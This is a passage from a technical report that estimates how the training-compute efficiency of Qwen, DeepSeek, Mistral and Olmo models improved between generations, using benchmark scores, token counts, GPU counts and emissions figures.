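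Two results from Alibaba suggest that the formula isn't far wrong. Qwen3 32B was trained on twice as much text as Qwen2.5 32B and scored only 0.3 points higher on MMLU. When preparing Qwen2, Yang and colleagues relaxed their quality filter to enlarge the dataset from 7 trillion tokens to 12 trillion, and found no significant improvement in the resulting model. That run would have taken 1.7 times the compute for about the same performance. They used the smaller dataset for every Qwen2 model except the 0.5B.

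### Each step from Qwen to Qwen3

The next table applies one method to every step. For each benchmark, the method fits a line through the older generation's dense models, calculates a multiplier for each newer dense model, and takes the median. Qwen2 0.5B is left out because it was trained on a different dataset. The last column shows the multiplier that 3x a year would give over the same months.

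| Step | Months | MMLU, uncorrected | MMLU, corrected | MATH, uncorrected | MATH, corrected | Field at 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen to Qwen1.5 | 5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen1.5 to Qwen2 | 4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 17 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1.9 |

The uncorrected MMLU column is the relevant one for a forecaster who knows only the declared compute, and its values are never far from 1. In Alibaba's own tests, Qwen1.5 72B scored 77.5% with 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, and fourteen months later Qwen3 8B scored 76.9% with 1.7 × 10^24. Alibaba used its improvements to make models smaller, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B. After correction, the Qwen comparison gives a multiplier of 7.3 with the refitted coefficients and 2.9 with the original ones, while the field-wide rate would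 give 3.6.

Drift was also uneven. The Qwen team reported only "minor improvements" in the base models of Qwen1.5. The next step, to Qwen2, was much larger. The corrected MMLU multipliers for its 1.5B, 7B and 72B models all lie between 3.4 and 3.6, although even a field improving at 10x a year would gain only 2.2x in the four months between the two releases. Yang and colleagues describe a stricter filter that used earlier Qwen models to remove poor text, along with much more code, mathematics and multilingual data. An analyst who assumed that each step would match the previous one would have underestimated the gain in Qwen2 and then overestimated the gain in Qwen2.5.

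The corrected MATH figures are too large to take literally. Multiplied together, they imply that Alibaba became about 1,400 times more efficient in 19 months. The Chinchilla formula predicts loss on general text and does not account for a developer putting far more mathematics into its training data. Some of the gain may not reflect greater ability, since there is evidence that Qwen2.5's training data included test problems from MATH.

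MATH scores are also erratic within a single generation. Qwen1.5 72B scored 34.1%, slightly below the 32B model's 36.1%. A 110B model, which the Qwen team added in April 2024 and described as using the same recipe, scored 49.6%. Qwen2 72B is 17 points better than Qwen1.5 72B but only 1.5 points better than Qwen1.5 110B. In Qwen3 too, the 8B, 14B and 32B models score 60.8%, 62.0% and 61.6%, even though the 32B used four times as much compute as the 8B. The uncorrected MATH multipliers of about 1.5 for the last two steps are more believable, but they are medians of widely scattered values, which for Qwen3 range from 0.6 for the 32B model to 2.3 for the 8B.

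### Mixture-of-experts models

The dense models understate what Alibaba could get from its compute by 2025, because its flagship was no longer dense. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for each token. It took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 39% less than Qwen2.5 72B, and scores higher than that model on all 15 benchmarks in *Qwen3 Technical Report*. The multiplier is therefore at least 1.6. The curves of the dense Qwen2.5 models give a multiplier of 1.9 on MMLU and 3.3 on MATH, with no correction for over-training.

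Much of that gain comes from the architecture. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 3 billion active parameters, was trained on the same data as the dense Qwen3 14B with less than a quarter of the compute, and scores slightly higher on MMLU (81.4% against 81.1%). It leads on 10 of the 15 benchmarks, though not on MATH.

But Alibaba had released mixture-of-experts models before Qwen3. The table compares each one on MMLU with the dense models of its generation. The compute for Qwen2-57B-A14B includes that of the dense 7B model Alibaba built it from, and the figures for the two Qwen2.5 models are based on an assumed 18 trillion tokens.

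| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | Multiplier against dense models of the same generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | 57B | 14B | 25% | 6.7 × 10^23 | 76.5% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | 42B | 6B | 14% | 6.5 × 10^23 | 79.5% | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 271B | 37B | 14% | 4.0 × 10^24 | 85.0% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B | 3B | 10% | 6.5 × 10^23 | 81.4% | 5.7 |
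| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235B | 22B | 9% | 4.8 × 10^24 | 87.8% | 2.7 |

The advantage over dense models grew with each generation, partly because Alibaba activated a smaller share of the parameters and partly because the dense models fell further behind as they became more over-trained.

Comparing mixture-of-experts models with each other gives less unusual results. Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen3-30B-A3B took the same compute, if the token count for Turbo is right. The newer model's lead is equivalent to a compute multiplier of 1.4 on MMLU and 1.5 on MATH. For the larger pair, Qwen2.5-Plus and Qwen3-235B-A22B, the multipliers are 1.5 on MMLU and 2.6 on MATH. The field-wide rate gives a multiplier of 1.9 for the period, which is within this range. A forecaster who started from the Qwen2.5 mixture-of-experts models would have found nothing unusual about Qwen3, but one who had only the dense Qwen2.5 curve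 would have underestimated Qwen3-235B-A22B on both benchmarks.

### The Qwen3-Next claim

In September 2025, less than five months after Qwen3, Alibaba released Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which activates about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next*, the base model beats Qwen3 32B on most benchmarks and took 9.3% as many GPU-hours to train.

The saving in operations is even larger. Alibaba trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, sampled uniformly from the 36 trillion used for Qwen3. By the 6ND rule, that took 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3.9% of the compute for Qwen3 32B. If the two models are equally good, the multiplier is about 26 per FLOP and 11 per GPU-hour. The difference suggests that the chips completed fewer than half as many counted operations per hour on the new model. That is plausible for a very sparse model, which moves a lot of data between chips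 for relatively little arithmetic. The 6ND rule also leaves out some operations, which may explain part of the difference.

Both figures are far larger than the field-wide rate would produce in that time (1.5x at 3x a year, or 2.4x at 10x a year). But comparing against Qwen3 32B makes the gains look larger, because that model is dense, heavily over-trained, and falls below the line through the other dense Qwen3 models on MMLU.

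The 26-fold reduction in compute is the product of a factor of 10.7 from activating fewer parameters and a factor of 2.4 from training on fewer tokens. Alibaba could have achieved most of the second reduction without any new technique. According to the refitted formula, cutting the training data for a model with 3 billion parameters from 36 trillion tokens to 15 trillion raises the reducible loss by only about 3%. This estimate is rough because the formula wasn't fitted to mixtures of experts, but it suggests that a good part of the improvement came from reversing earlier over-training.

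Qwen3-30B-A3B is a better reference, since it also has about 3 billion active parameters. Alibaba Cloud claims that Qwen3-Next significantly outperforms it with less than 80% of the GPU-hours. Measured in FLOP, Qwen3-Next used 42% as much compute, which gives an efficiency multiplier of at least 2.4. That is still fast progress for a few months, and better data can't explain it, because both models' training text came from the same collection. The most likely cause is the increase in the number of experts, from 128 in Qwen3 to 512 in Qwen3-Next. Alibaba Cloud reports that adding experts while keeping the number of active ones fixed steadily lowered training loss.

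The other main change was to replace standard attention in three-quarters of the layers with Gated DeltaNet, which needs less compute and whose compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Alibaba Cloud found that this mixture worked better than either mechanism alone, and that training the model to predict several tokens at once also improved it. It doesn't say how much each change contributed, and no outsider has repeated the comparison by training both designs on the same data.

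### A one-time change or a trend

A developer can move from dense models to mixtures of experts only once, but Alibaba spread the benefit over several releases by making its models sparser each time. The share of parameters active for each token fell from 25% in Qwen2 to 14% in Qwen2.5, about 10% in Qwen3 and under 4% in Qwen3-Next. Over the fifteen months from Qwen2 to Qwen3-Next, the benefit would have looked like a trend, and extrapolating it would have worked well.

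The trend towards sparser models seems to have stopped there. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.5, whose largest open model activates 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters, or 4.3%, and, according to SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5*, is built on the Qwen3-Next architecture. The Qwen team's release list also includes models with 122 billion and 35 billion parameters, which activate 8% to 9%. Sparser models need more memory for the same number of operations, and the GPU-hour figures for Qwen3-Next suggest that they also use chips less efficiently, so Alibaba has practical reasons not to make its models much sparser. Alibaba may find other improvements of similar size, but the gains from sparsity between 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence that it will.

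Architecture is therefore almost as useful to know as training compute when inferring a model's abilities. A Qwen3 model trained with around 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP could be a dense 3B or a mixture of experts that matches the dense 14B. The dense 14B took nearly 5 times as much compute, a larger difference than the field's efficiency gain in a year at 3x a year.

### Where disclosure stops

Qwen3-Next is the last of these generations with a published token count. Its model card lists 15 trillion tokens of pretraining, while the card for Qwen3.5 9B gives no token count. The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5 signals that China's open-weight AI race is far from* reports Alibaba's statement that Qwen3.5 was trained on considerably more data than its predecessor, with stricter filtering. If the predecessor is Qwen3, training the 397B Qwen3.5 model took more than 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, but nothing published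 sets an upper limit.

Alibaba's main efficiency claim for Qwen3.5 can't be turned into a multiplier either. The Decoder reports that the model matches Qwen3-Max-Base, which has over a trillion parameters. This compares the models' total size but not their training compute. Alibaba also trained the models on images and enlarged the vocabulary from about 150,000 tokens to 250,000, so a token no longer represents the same amount of text.

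The Qwen team has released the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so anyone can test it alongside Qwen3-30B-A3B with the same software. But its training compute is proportional to its token count, which is uncertain. If it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, it took about the same compute as the older model, and any lead would be a gain in efficiency. If it was trained on 72 trillion, the efficiency multiplier would be half as large, and a modest lead could reflect no gain in efficiency.

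## DeepSeek: large steps with published costs

DeepSeek still publishes token counts for its newest models, so outsiders can follow its compute efficiency up to September 2026. For V3 it also published GPU-hours, which show how much of the low cost came from doing fewer operations. But DeepSeek often releases only one or two model sizes per generation, which is too few to fit a dependable curve. An analyst therefore has to use a slope from another developer's models.

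The table gives base-model scores. The first score comes from DeepSeek's model card for V2, those for V2 and V3 from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, those for V3.2 and V4 from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the last from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The token counts for the first two models are the commonly cited figures. Compute is calculated with the 6ND rule, using active parameters, and includes any earlier training a model builds on.

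| Model | Date | Active and total parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | November 2023 | 67B, 67B | 2.0T | 8.0 × 10^23 | 71.3% | – |
| V2 | May 2024 | 21B, 236B | 8.1T | 1.0 × 10^24 | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| V3 | December 2024 | 37B, 671B | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10^24 | 87.1% | 64.4% |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | 37B, 671B | 15.6T | 3.5 × 10^24 | – | – |
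| V3.2 | December 2025 | 37B, 671B | 16.6T | 3.7 × 10^24 | 87.8% | 65.5% |
| V4-Flash | June 2026 | 13B, 284B | 32T | 2.5 × 10^24 | 88.7% | 68.3% |
| V4-Pro | June 2026 | 49B, 1,600B | 33T | 9.7 × 10^24 | 90.1% | 73.5% |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16B, 552B | 45T | 4.3 × 10^24 | – | 74.1% |

### From the 67B model to V3

The next table shows the multipliers for the first two steps. Each multiplier comes from drawing a line through the older model's score, with a slope borrowed from the Llama models, and finding where that line reaches the newer model's score. The MMLU slopes are those of Llama 2 and Llama 3. On BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), the set of varied reasoning tasks, both Llama generations have a slope of about 1.1.

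| Benchmark and slope | 67B to V2 | V2 to V3 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, slope 0.95 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| MMLU, slope 0.71 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| BBH, slope 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Field at 3x a year | 1.6 | 2.0 |

V2 improved somewhat faster than the field, and V3 roughly kept pace with it. V2 scored 7 points higher on MMLU than the 67B model with only 27% more compute. With the 0.95 slope, the extra compute alone would have raised the score from 71.3% to about 73%. V3 gained almost 9 points over V2, but it used 3.2 times as much compute, which alone would have raised the score from 78.4% to 85.5%.

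Comparing V2 and V3 hardly requires an over-training correction, because DeepSeek trained both on about 400 tokens per active parameter. The choice of benchmark matters more. On MMLU-Pro, the two slopes from the 809-model study give multipliers of 1.7 and 5.5. V3 also does worse than V2 on 5 of the 32 benchmarks in the V3 report, including three reading tests and WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning.

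Loss provides a check that doesn't depend on exam questions. The V3 report gives each model's loss on the Pile, a mixed collection of text, in bits per byte, which allows for differences between tokenizers. Loss fell from 0.606 for V2 to 0.548 for V3. If a tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by 11%, as Kaplan and colleagues found, getting the same improvement from compute alone would take about 7.3 times as much. Dividing by the actual 3.2-fold increase in compute gives an efficiency multiplier of 2.3. This is approximate, since Kaplan and colleagues studied much smaller models, but it supports a multiplier of around 2.

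### What the ablations explain

The main change from the 67B model to V2 was replacing a dense model with a mixture of experts. DeepSeek's version uses many small experts, so each token can draw on a more specific combination of them, plus shared experts that process every token. V2 also introduced compressed attention, which stores a short summary of each earlier token in place of its full keys and values (the numbers that attention looks up). The V3 report's ablations, experiments that change one part of a recipe at a time, test neither change because V2 already had both. But Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage of a mixture of experts over a dense model at about 2x, which could account for most of V2's gain.

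The ablations do test three changes that DeepSeek made for V3. One is multi-token prediction, in which a small extra module learns to predict one token further ahead. DeepSeek trained two pairs of models, with 15.7 billion and 228.7 billion total parameters, and added the module to one model in each pair. In the larger pair, the module raised HumanEval from 44.5% to 53.7% but lowered MMLU from 67.5% to 66.6%. With the slopes used earlier for Llama, the HumanEval gain would correspond to a multiplier of 2.8 and the MMLU loss to a multiplier of 0.9. Loss on the Pile barely changed in either pair. Multi-token prediction may well help with code, but these results don't show a general gain in efficiency.

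DeepSeek also changed how the model spreads tokens over its experts. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, which can interfere with learning. DeepSeek removed most of the penalty and adjusted a small bias for each expert, making busy experts less likely to receive the next tokens. In similar pairs of models, this lowered loss on the Pile by 0.4% to 0.6%, equivalent to using roughly 1.1 times as much compute.

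The third change was 8-bit training. In tests on models similar in size to V2 and its smaller version, loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. So V3 lost at most about 5% of its compute efficiency in exchange for faster arithmetic.

Together, the tested changes explain only a small part of the multiplier of about 2. In the V3 report, DeepSeek attributes the improvement to better architecture, larger scale and better data. It raised the proportion of mathematics and code and removed more duplicate text. It also almost tripled the total number of parameters, while the share active for each token fell from 8.9% to 5.5%. Some of V3's gain therefore probably came from greater sparsity, as it did for Alibaba's Qwen models. No published experiment separates the effect of sparsity from that of the data.

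### Fewer operations or cheaper ones

By the 6ND rule, V3's pretraining ran at about 343 trillion operations per second per chip. Meta achieved about 400 trillion with Llama 3.1 405B, using 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast in theory, but V3 has to send tokens between experts on different chips, and DeepSeek's H800 chips have slower connections than Meta's. Without the 8-bit arithmetic and the careful scheduling, V3's pretraining would probably have been much slower. V3 took about a tenth of the GPU-hours of Llama 3.1 405B because it needed less than a tenth of the operations.

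Lower precision can also make "FLOP" ambiguous. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* compares the cost of running models by counting an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. This is sensible for estimating cost. But if an analyst applied the same weighting to training and counted all of V3's operations as 8-bit, V3's compute would fall to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and its multiplier over V2 on MMLU would double from 1.4 to 2.8, even though the model was the same. Anyone who uses a declared compute figure therefore needs to know whether the developer weighted operations by precision.

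Changes to attention affect the count differently. The attention operations that the 6ND rule leaves out grow with the length of the text. For V3, they add roughly

61 layers × 128 heads × (192 + 128) × L ≈ 2.5 million × L

operations per token in the forward pass, where L is the sequence length and 192 and 128 are the sizes of each head's keys and values. The active parameters account for 74 billion. At 4,096 tokens, the length DeepSeek used for V3's pretraining, attention therefore adds 14%. At 32,768 tokens it more than doubles the total, and at 131,072 tokens it multiplies the total by more than 5.

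The published GPU-hours confirm that training on long text takes more compute per token. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 on about 126 billion tokens of longer sequences, which took 119,000 GPU-hours, over 5 times as many per token as the main run. The formula predicts 3.3 times as many operations per token. Slower computation could explain the rest, since DeepSeek kept the attention operations in higher precision.

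Compressed attention mainly reduces the memory a running model needs for earlier tokens, and does little to reduce these operations. DeepSeek has cut that memory per token by a factor of 437 between its first model and V4.1-Flash, a far larger improvement than any in its training efficiency. Sparse attention, which DeepSeek added in V3.2, does reduce the operations, because each token attends to only 2,048 selected earlier ones. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that V3.2 needs, even though it has more active parameters. But the 6ND rule doesn't count the operations that sparse attention saves, so the savings don't appear in the multiplier.

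V4.1-Flash's attention design makes some training runs practical. DeepSeek trained the model on sequences of about 65,000 tokens from the start. With V3's attention, a run at that length would need more than 3 times as many operations as the 6ND estimate.

### When a new version isn't a new generation

According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, V4 was DeepSeek's first new architecture since V3. V3.1 and V3.2 also started from V3's weights. To make V3.1, DeepSeek trained the V3 base model on another 839 billion tokens, mostly to extend the length of text it could handle, according to the V3.1 model card. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports training on a further 946 billion tokens to adapt V3.1 to sparse attention.

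This makes it unclear how much compute to assign to V3.2. By the 6ND rule, its own continued training took 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting only that compute would make DeepSeek seem almost 16 times more efficient than it was with V3, because the two models have nearly the same MMLU score. Counting everything since the start of V3 gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and an efficiency multiplier of about 1. The cumulative figure is clearly the right one here, but a developer could truthfully declare either.

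Even the cumulative figure is a little misleading, because V3.1's continued training was mainly on long documents, which does little to raise scores on benchmarks made of short questions. That training added about 6% to V3's pretraining compute by the 6ND rule, or about 15% when attention is included.

For these reasons, it makes more sense to treat V3, V3.1 and V3.2 as one generation. DeepSeek's own tests support this. When it compared an experimental version of V3.2 with the last version of V3.1, using the same post-training for both, the two performed similarly on standard benchmarks and in users' votes. By contrast, DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash from scratch with a new architecture and revised data, even though its name suggests a small update.

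Finished models improved much more than base models over this period. Post-training was a tiny part of V3's cost, but its budget for V3.2 exceeded 10% of the pretraining cost. DeepSeek reports that the finished V3.2 performs comparably to OpenAI's GPT-5. A forecast based on pretraining compute would have missed nearly all of the improvement in finished models.

### V4 and V4.1

For V4, DeepSeek changed the attention mechanism, the connections between layers and the optimiser, and roughly doubled the training text. V4-Flash used about two-thirds as much cumulative compute as V3.2 and scores higher on 17 of the 24 benchmarks in the V4 report. It scores lower on the other seven, including MATH and the programming test BigCodeBench.

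Since V4 has two sizes, an analyst can reverse the usual method and estimate how much compute the V4 recipe would need to match V3.2. This works best where V4-Pro clearly beats V4-Flash. On MMLU, for example, the gap is only 1.4 points, which makes the line between them too flat to use. On the eight benchmarks where the gap is at least 5 points, the multipliers run from 0.8 on MATH to 4.4 on HumanEval, with a median of 2.3. Comparing V4-Pro alone with V3.2 on MMLU-Pro gives a multiplier of 2.7 with the shallower slope from the 809-model study and 1.2 with the steeper one.

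The V3 and V4 reports are about eighteen months apart. In that time, a field improving 3x a year would gain 5.2x, and even one improving 2x a year would gain 2.8x. DeepSeek's base models therefore seem to have improved more slowly than the field, though over-training hides some of the gain. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on about 2,500 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 450 for V3.2. The Chinchilla formula can't be used to estimate how much gain this hides, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to dense models. The 6ND figures for V4 may also be slightly too low, since training was unstable and DeepSeek sometimes had to go back to an earlier point in training and repeat work.

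V4.1-Flash complicates the compute count because it has 8 billion active parameters while reading a prompt and 16 billion while writing. Most prompt tokens skip the second half of the network. In pretraining, the model has to predict text throughout each document, so tokens presumably pass through both halves. Using 16 billion gives 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while using 8 billion would halve that and double the apparent efficiency.

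*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the base model as comparable to V4-Pro, which took more than twice the compute, but it leads V4-Pro on only 4 of 16 text benchmarks. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, it scores 42.3%, against 55.2% for V4-Pro and 30.1% for V4-Flash. Recall among these three models therefore rises with total parameters, which the compute count does not include. Measured against the line through the two V4 models, V4.1-Flash has a median multiplier of 1.2 on the seven benchmarks with a gap of at least 5 points. That is about what a field improving at 3x a year would gain in three months. About an eighth of its training data included images, which may have done little for its text scores.

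DeepSeek also reports improvements of 5% to 10% on private documents and code that it kept out of training. If these are reductions in loss relative to V4-Pro, they would imply multipliers of roughly 6 to 18. Such tests are harder to prepare for than public benchmarks, but this result may not reflect general efficiency, because DeepSeek added more recent code to the training data, which would help the model predict the company's own recent code.

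### Steady progress or jumps

DeepSeek's compute efficiency has improved in steps. The first three new generations each brought a gain of very roughly 2x, although the time between generations ranged from five to eighteen months. In the year between V3 and V3.2, the base models hardly changed. A forecaster who assumed a 3x gain each year would have expected V3.2 to need a third of V3's compute for the same performance, but it used slightly more compute than V3.

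Averaged over about 31 months, DeepSeek's large steps come to a little less than the 3x a year suggested for base models across the field. Multiplying the MMLU gains for V2 and V3 by the median gain for V4 gives a total of 6.6x to 15x, depending on the slope, or 2.1x to 2.9x a year. This estimate mixes benchmarks and does not correct for over-training. For DeepSeek, knowing whether a model came from a new pretraining run would therefore have been more useful than knowing how many months had passed.

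## Mistral and Olmo: little disclosure and full disclosure

Mistral AI, a French company founded in 2023, releases the weights of most of its models but usually doesn't say how many tokens it trained them on. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, releases almost everything about its Olmo models, including the training data, the code and thousands of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Comparing the two shows how much of the uncertainty in a compute multiplier comes from missing information.

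### What Mistral has disclosed

| Model | Date | Active and total parameters | Training hardware | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7B, 7B | – | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 13B, 47B | – | – |
| Large 2 | July 2024 | 123B, 123B | – | – |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | 41B, 675B | 3,000 H200 GPUs | – |
| Large 4 | October 2026 (preview) | 49B to 52B, about 1,050B | 3,800 to 4,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs | Two months |

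The token count is missing for all five. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) compare Ai2's models with many others by training compute, but they couldn't estimate it for any Mistral model.

The unknown number of training tokens matters even for the smallest model, Mistral 7B. It averages 58.9% across the ten benchmarks in that comparison, while Llama 2 13B averages 54.1%. If Mistral used 2 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 2, training took 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about half as much as Llama 2 13B, and Mistral's training recipe was clearly more efficient. If it used 8 trillion, training took about twice as much compute as Llama 2 13B, and the extra compute could explain the whole lead.

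Mistral has disclosed a little more over time. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) gives the number of chips that trained Large 3, but not how long they ran. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), which grades models on openness, lists available base weights for Large 3 but no training code, preprint or datasheet. The small Ministral 3 models in the same release wouldn't help to fit a curve, because Mistral pruned and distilled them from a larger model.

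### A ceiling from emissions

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports an environmental audit of Large 2, which *Mistral Measures LLM Consumption of Energy, Water, and Materials* lists at 123 billion parameters. The audit puts the model's greenhouse gas emissions at the equivalent of 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An outsider can turn that figure into a limit on training compute in four steps:

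1. Remove the emissions that didn't come from running the model. TechSpot reported that training and use together caused 85.5% of the total, which leaves 17,400 tonnes.
2. Divide by the emissions from each unit of electricity. At 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, roughly what a grid with a lot of fossil fuel produces, this gives 44 million kilowatt-hours.
3. Divide by the power each chip needs. An Nvidia H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling, so this gives 31 million GPU-hours.
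4. Multiply by the chip's working speed. At 400 trillion operations per second, as Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, the limit is 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

This limit is too loose to be useful. A model of Large 2's size would have to train on 61 trillion tokens to reach it, over three times as many as Alibaba reported for Qwen2.5 later that year. If the model were trained on a cleaner grid that emitted 0.05 kg per kilowatt-hour, the limit would be eight times higher.

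The main problem is that Mistral's total combines training with use. *Life Cycle Assessment of an LLM from Mistral AI*, by Carbone 4, the consultancy that did the audit, confirms that the audit covered both, as well as hardware manufacture. If training caused a tenth of the emissions from running the model, it took 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would mean an ordinary 6 trillion tokens. The period of use is also unclear, because Mistral gives the total "as of January 2025, and after 18 months of usage", but Large 2 had been out for only six months by then.

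### Chips, days and utilisation

The number of chips and the length of the run give a much better estimate:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that goes into useful operations. Calculating it for Large 3 requires the training time, which is unknown. Large 3 is close in size to DeepSeek-V3. If each of its 3,000 chips ran at V3's rate of 343 trillion operations per second, each month of training would add about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train on about 11 trillion tokens. The run could plausibly have lasted one month or four.

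Large 4 is the first Mistral flagship for which both the GPU count and the training time are public. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* reports that Mistral trained it from scratch in two months on about 4,000 GPUs, while Gerke's *Large 4* gives the company's own figure as 3,800. Two months on 3,800 GPUs is about 2.0 × 10^10 GPU-seconds. Nvidia's stated peak for each of these chips is about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. The next table shows three assumptions about the chips' actual speed.

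| Assumption | Operations per second per GPU | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 16-bit peak | 0.5 × 10^15 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 32T |
| 17% of the 8-bit peak, as for DeepSeek-V3 | 0.87 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 56T |
| 30% of the 8-bit peak | 1.5 × 10^15 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 96T |

The last column gives the token counts implied by dividing compute by six times the active parameters, which Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) puts at 52 billion. These counts suggest that the lower half of the range is more likely, since the largest count DeepSeek has published is 45 trillion. But chips also run attention operations that the 6ND rule leaves out, so the implied counts are probably somewhat too high.

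*La start-up française Mistral AI dévoile un aperçu de Mistral Large 4* reports that training drew about 10 megawatts, or 2.6 kilowatts per GPU. That is plausible once cooling and networking are included, so it supports the number of chips. But it is almost no help in estimating how well Mistral used them, so it doesn't narrow the range.

Besides two months of pretraining, Large 4's training included reinforcement learning, which the table doesn't count. The reinforcement learning was still going on when Mistral released the preview. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that after three more weeks of it, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 28% to 41%.

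Epoch AI uses similar evidence to fill gaps in its databases. Even the estimates it labels "confident" are meant to be accurate only to within a factor of three. Outsiders sometimes infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores, but these estimates can't be used to measure efficiency because they already assume a particular efficiency.

### From uncertain compute to an uncertain multiplier

The multiplier is inversely proportional to the new model's training compute, so a threefold uncertainty in that compute becomes a threefold uncertainty in the multiplier. Suppose a curve fitted for Large 3's recipe showed that the recipe would need 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP to match Large 4, which came out ten months later. The multiplier would be 3 if Mistral trained Large 4 with 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and 1 if it used 3.0 × 10^25. A multiplier of 3 is somewhat better than the 2.5 that a field improving at 3x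 a year would achieve in ten months, while a multiplier of 1 means no improvement in compute efficiency. At that rate, a threefold uncertainty in compute is equivalent to a year of the field's progress.

The older model's compute is uncertain too. If each model's compute has a threefold range, the multiplier's range could be ninefold in the worst case, or about 4.7-fold if the two errors are independent. The effect on a predicted score is smaller. With Llama 2's slope on MMLU, three times as much compute adds 0.45 log-odds, raising a forecast of 70% to 79%.

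Despite this uncertainty, Mistral looks less efficient than DeepSeek was with V4.1-Flash under every assumption in the table, at least before counting post-training. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores of 38 for the Large 4 preview, 39 for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and 36 for an August version of V4-Pro. V4.1-Flash took 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, so Mistral used between 2.3 and 7 times as much pretraining compute for a slightly lower score. The comparison with V4-Pro is less clear, because V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That makes Mistral about as efficient at the low end of its compute range and roughly a third as efficient at the high end.

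Partial disclosure can cause the same problem. Walsh and colleagues note that Alibaba described Qwen2.5 as trained on a "maximum of 18 trillion tokens" and declined to give exact token counts for each model size. If the true average were 9 trillion, the multiplier from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 would double and the next one, to Qwen3, would halve. Published compute figures can also contain mistakes. The same paper lists Qwen2.5 32B at 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in one table and 3.5 × 10^24 in another, and only the second figure fits 18 trillion tokens.

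### Three versions of Olmo

None of these problems affects Olmo. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first generation in February 2024. Ai2 released a revised 7B model, Olmo 0424, in April and Olmo 2 in November, and later added 32B and 1B models to Olmo 2.

Walsh and colleagues tested the base models with the same software on ten benchmarks. They used six while developing Olmo 2 and held out the other four (AGIEval, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA) so that they couldn't tune the recipe to those four.

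| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Average of ten | Six used in development | Four held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 1 7B | 1.0 × 10^23 | 38.3% | 45.6% | 27.3% |
| Olmo 0424 7B | 1.0 × 10^23 | 50.7% | 59.1% | 38.1% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 3.5 × 10^22 | 43.7% | 47.7% | 37.7% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.8 × 10^23 | 62.9% | 67.1% | 56.7% |
| Olmo 2 13B | 4.6 × 10^23 | 68.3% | 72.7% | 61.6% |
| Olmo 2 32B | 1.3 × 10^24 | 73.3% | 77.1% | 67.8% |

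Each of the two older versions has only one model in the table, so the multipliers have to be calculated from Olmo 2's curve, using the same reversed method as for DeepSeek-V4. Olmo 0424's average of 50.7% lies between the scores of Olmo 2 1B and 7B. Interpolating between them in log-odds shows that Olmo 2 would match that average at 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which gives a multiplier of 1.6.

Olmo 1 7B scores lower than even Olmo 2 1B, which was trained with about a third of the compute. The total multiplier from Olmo 1 to Olmo 2 is therefore at least 2.9, and extending the line slightly below the 1B model gives 4.6. The next table divides this multiplier into two steps, and its corrected column uses the refitted Chinchilla coefficients.

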